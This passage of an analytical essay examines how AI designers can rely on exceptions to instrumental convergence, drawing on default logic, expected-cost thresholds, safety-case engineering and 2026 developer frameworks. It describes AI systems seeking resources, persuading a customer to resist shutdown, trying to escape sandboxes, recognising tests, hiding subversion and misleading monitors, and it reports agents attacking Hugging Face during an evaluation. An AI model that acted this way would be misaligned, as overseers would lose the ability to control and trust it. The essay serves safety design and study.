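Arbital recommends a compromise: designers list the kinds of action an AI may take instead of those it may not. An incomplete list is safer this way, since an action nobody thought of is forbidden by default. But the entries can still be too broad. A system allowed to email customers may be able to persuade one to object to its shutdown. The designer can forbid emails about shutdown, but the system could get the same result by making the customer depend on a service that only it provides.

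## Using an incomplete list of exceptions in design

A list of permitted actions forbids by default any action nobody thought of. Designers can use the convergence claim as a similar default, by assuming it applies to an agent unless they know the agent is an exception. Yudkowsky's Arbital article suggests this use. He presents the claim as a warning, not a forecast, and if a design relies on an agent acquiring no further resources, he asks designers to flag that as a load-bearing assumption. He asks this only about resources, but his reasoning seems to apply to any exception that a plan depends on, such as an agent's indifference to shutdown.

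He allows that somebody could invent a strange situation in which the best way to make paperclips is to gather no resources. But describing such a situation doesn't show that the real world is probably like that. A designer who relies on an exception therefore has to give evidence that it covers her own system, and if the evidence is inconclusive, she has to plan as though the exception doesn't apply. She bears the burden of proof, as the prosecution does in a criminal court, which acquits when the evidence falls short even if the judge suspects the defendant is guilty.

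On this reading, a missing exception is not dangerous, because it only leads the designer to take a precaution she didn't need. An exception that is too broad is dangerous. "Agents with modest goals", for instance, would wrongly exempt the button-presser that uses up another star. Every exception the designer relies on therefore has to be true of her system.

### The potato in the exhaust pipe

AI researchers met a version of this problem long before anyone worried about convergence, when they tried to make programs reason about everyday plans. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, named it the *qualification problem* in the 1970s. Turning the key will start a car only if there is petrol in the tank, the battery works and, in the standard example, nobody has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe. Drivers don't check for potatoes before they turn the key, and a program that had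 to rule out every such obstacle first would never act.

McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone could object that the boat might leak, or could suggest walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. McCarthy's method lets a program assume that the only obstacles and means of crossing are those that follow from what it has been told. This is sensible for a puzzle but risky for predicting a capable agent, which may well look for means that the program hasn't been told about.

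Raymond Reiter proposed a different formal treatment in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980). His default rules have the form

A : B / C

which means: if you know A, and B is consistent with everything you know, conclude C. For birds, A is "Tweety is a bird", and B and C are both "Tweety can fly". Somebody who knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that it can fly, and withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary deduction never works like this, because a valid conclusion still follows however many premises we add.

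An indefinite hedge requires that no exception exists, whereas Reiter's rule requires only that the reasoner's knowledge doesn't imply one. A reasoner can often check what her own knowledge implies, although Reiter showed that no mechanical procedure can do so in every case. The rule avoids the falsity-or-emptiness dilemma only because it prescribes what to conclude instead of describing birds, so someone can follow it perfectly and still be wrong about an ostrich.

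A convergence default would be:

*a* is a capable agent : *a* will pursue X / *a* will pursue X

A more trusting designer might prefer a training default:

*a* has had training against X : *a* will not pursue X / *a* will not pursue X

Many real systems satisfy both starting conditions. Whichever rule the designer applies first then blocks the other, and Reiter's logic allows either set of conclusions. A common way to break the tie is to prefer the more specific rule, as we do when we trust what we know about penguins over what we know about birds in general. That would favour the training default, since only some capable agents have had training against X. But a more specific rule isn't necessarily reliable, and following this one could be disastrous if the training often fails.

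### Choosing the default by the cost of error

Suppose a designer thinks that her system is exempt with a probability of 0.9. She can take a precaution, such as cutting the system off from the internet, which costs 1 unit. If she relies on the exemption and it fails, she loses 100 units. The expected losses are:

- rely on the exemption: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- take the precaution: 1

She should take the precaution, although she thinks it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. If being wrong cost only 5 units, relying on the exemption would have an expected loss of 0.5, and she should rely on it. In general, if *p* is the probability that the exemption holds, *c* the cost of the precaution and *L* the loss from wrongly doing without it, she should rely on the exemption only if

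p > 1 − c/L

The threshold is 0.99 when the loss is 100 times the cost, and 0.9999 when it is 10,000 times the cost. The same evidence about a model can therefore justify trusting it with a maths test but not with a power station.

The calculation assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents the loss in only half of the cases where the exemption fails, the expected loss with the precaution is 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 6. That is still lower than the expected loss of 10 without it, but not running the system at all might now be the better choice, depending on what the designer would give up.

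Some developers already use defaults of this kind. In a 2024 sketch of a safety argument, Anthropic counts a model as having triggered an evaluation for a dangerous capability when its developers cannot rule out the capability, while granting that the model may lack it. OpenAI has proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese press report of September 2026. Nobody has to establish that the alert is genuine before the run pauses. An unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, but ignoring a genuine alert could do far more harm.

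But someone has to estimate the probability of 0.9, and a designer who wants to skip the precaution has a motive to overestimate it. She also has to estimate the probability that the exemption fails in a way nobody has considered. Safety engineers have long faced both problems.

### How safety engineers record their doubts

Nobody can list every way an aircraft or a nuclear reactor might fail. In many industries, the people responsible for a system write a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An *assurance case* is the same kind of argument for any important property, such as security. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument.

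In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein build the whole argument around defeaters, which are reasons for doubt. They argue that an engineer becomes more confident in a claim by eliminating its defeaters. One of their examples is the claim that a lamp will come on when someone flips the switch. The bulb might be broken, so the engineer shakes it and hears no rattle. But she might be hard of hearing, which casts doubt on the evidence, or the bulb might be of a type that doesn't rattle when it breaks, which casts doubt on the inference from the evidence.

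They write the resulting confidence as *i*|*n*, meaning that the engineer has eliminated *i* of the *n* defeaters she has identified. This is not a probability, and 3|3 doesn't mean that the lamp is certain to work. If somebody thinks of a fourth defeater, the score drops to 3|4, even though the lamp hasn't changed. They also add a general defeater, that there may be reasons for failure the engineer has not identified. She can't eliminate it by checking the lamp again, but she can offer evidence about the search, such as who looked for problems, what method they used and how well it has worked on similar systems. As with Hempel's provisos, even a diligent search can't guarantee that nothing has been missed.

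Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a stricter standard in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers, where they ask for each step of the argument to be deductively valid as far as possible. Anyone who splits a claim into parts must therefore add and justify a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. Suppose a designer argues that her system cannot get more computing power because it cannot rent servers, break into other machines or persuade its operators to supply more. Her argument is valid only if she adds the side-claim that there is no other way to get computing power, which is an indefinite hedge. Writing the side-claim down lets a reviewer see which assumption to challenge, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

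Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for a justification that no credible new doubt would overturn. They accept that engineers won't resolve every defeater, because the world is uncertain. Engineers record the unresolved ones as residual doubts, and someone has to decide explicitly that the risk is acceptable or unavoidable. A doubt nobody has thought of can't be recorded this way. The argument covers it only through the side-claims about completeness, so a weak justification for any of those claims weakens the whole case.

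For aircraft, engineers can support such side-claims with decades of accident reports. AI developers have much shorter records, and their systems change quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. In Goodenough and colleagues' notation, it increased *n* and then worked to increase *i*. The new tests make those failures less likely to recur, but the episode is also evidence that the previous search missed something important, which is a reason for caution about the next search.

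### What developers' safety cases assume

In proposals from 2024, the argument for a system's safety depended on what the system could do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could argue that current systems were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous systems, developers would have to argue that safeguards worked or that the system would not use its capabilities for harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguished arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness, and added a fourth kind, for very powerful systems, that relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

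Each kind of argument assumes a different exception to convergence. An agent that is unable to cause a catastrophe may want X but lack the means. A controlled agent has some means, but people or other machines stop it from using them. A trustworthy agent could pursue X but doesn't. As systems become more capable, the argument from inability stops working, and the safety case has to rely more on exceptions that are harder to verify.

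The early sketches were explicitly incomplete. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, wrote that nobody should expect high confidence from sketches made in 2024, which were meant to map uncertainties and open problems. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, about systems that might covertly pursue their own goals, said its sketch lacked details that a strong safety case would need.

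OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards before release for any system that reached "High" capability in a tracked category, and during development too for any that reached "Critical". The tracked categories were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, which are both close to convergent strategies, were only "research categories" because they did not yet meet all of OpenAI's criteria. One criterion was that a risk had to be measurable. This is understandable in a framework built on thresholds, but it made the burden of proof lighter for some behaviours that convergence arguments predict. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applied the company's process for severe risks to some internal uses of its models, where the risk came from circumventing oversight.

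In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess how models behaved. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigor of aviation safety cases would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In effect, OpenAI conceded that the list of defeaters would remain incomplete.

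The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and block progress above certain thresholds. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knew it was a test. Developers should also use versions of the model still in training to attack the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so a case that met all of them would not settle what the model might do when people use it.

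In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the guidelines, which also call for dissents and an item headed "residual risk completeness". Commenting on that item, he wrote that he still worried about "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of treating a list of known risks as the whole risk. He doubted that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thought OpenAI should follow them anyway. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard had stopped it. That seems right, because if an agent tries to escape and the sandbox stops it, the assumption that it wouldn't try was still wrong.

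By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In the research stage it therefore relies heavily on containment, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains access during deployment, safety depends more on alignment. But much of the evidence about alignment comes from the research stage, when the model had fewer opportunities to misbehave. The safety case for deployment must therefore also assume that the model will behave as well when it has more access.

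Outside reviewers can test some of these assumptions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, will assess four claims inside OpenAI:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
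- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable

The claim about detectability supports the other three. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence. Apollo will also publish the questions it couldn't assess, which gives readers part of the list of residual doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a general burden of proof, under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief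 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its developer having to show that it was safe.

### Can a designer ever answer the warning?

A critic could object that the warning "this system may still pursue X" is useless because it applies to every design. Every safety case leaves some defeater unexamined, so the warning gives no reason to choose one design over another. Successful tests could not refute it either, because whoever issued it could always say that the right opportunity had not yet arisen, just as Lange's runner has an excuse for every slow mile.

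The objection is sound against somebody who repeats the warning whatever the evidence, but the cost-of-error rule doesn't require certainty. In the earlier example, the designer can rely on the exemption once its probability exceeds 0.99, so she can ask which tests could raise it that high. Suppose one test passes every exempt system but also passes one in five of the others. Out of 1,000 systems like hers, 900 are exempt and pass, and 20 of the other 100 also pass. A system that passes still has about a 2.2% chance of not being exempt, above the 1% she can accept, so she should take the precaution whatever the result. If the test passed only one in twenty of the non-exempt systems, the chance would fall to about 0.55%, and a pass would justify relying on the exemption. She can work out before running such a test that it must pass fewer than about one in eleven non-exempt systems for a pass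 to justify skipping the precaution.

The calculation also shows how much a test is worth. Without a test, her best option is to take the precaution every time, at a cost of 1. With a perfect test, she would take the precaution only for the 10% of systems that fail, at an average cost of 0.1. The perfect test is therefore worth 0.9 to her, and the one that passes one in five is worth nothing.

Developers can also use the convergence claim to decide what to test. An agent that seeks resources only because they serve its goal has no reason to seek more when they wouldn't help or are out of reach, so a test under those conditions can't distinguish it from an exempt agent. In the shutdown experiments, models always complied when the request came after they had submitted their answers, but that doesn't show how they would react to an interruption. A useful test has to make the behavior both possible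 and useful for the agent's goal. Developers can test containment, too, without waiting for a model to try to escape on its own. OpenAI instructs teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer points out that a problem can be too rare to show up in evaluations but still common enough to occur in deployment. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will miss it, but a million runs in deployment would include about 100 failures. Clymer expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly about problems like this. The post also mentions the worry that asking developers to argue for safety will encourage motivated reasoning, which is a good reason to have someone else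 look for the defeaters.

Designers can also use the warning to rank designs when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose one design is safe only if the agent doesn't want more computing power. A second design uses the same agent but adds a limit on computing power, enforced by a separate machine. As long as the limit creates no new danger, the second design is safe whenever the first is, and also when the agent wants more computing power but the limit holds, so a designer can prefer it on safety grounds without a list of exceptions.

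Most comparisons are less clear-cut. A tightly contained agent with doubtful goals is safe in some cases where a well-trained agent with internet access is not, and the reverse is also true. Adding safeguards helps, but how much depends on whether their failures are independent. If they are, three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 1,000 cases. Failures are less independent when a capable agent is trying to get out, because the skill that lets it find a gap in the sandbox may also help it mislead the monitor. The designer should therefore also flag independence as an assumption that the design's safety depends on.

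If the possible loss is permanent human disempowerment, *L* may be so large that no feasible test brings *p* above the threshold. The warning then rules out every plan that relies on the exemption alone, and the designer has to add safeguards, give the system less access or not build it. The objection is strongest when every available design depends on the same untestable assumption. She then has no way to rank the designs, and can avoid the assumption only by not building the system.
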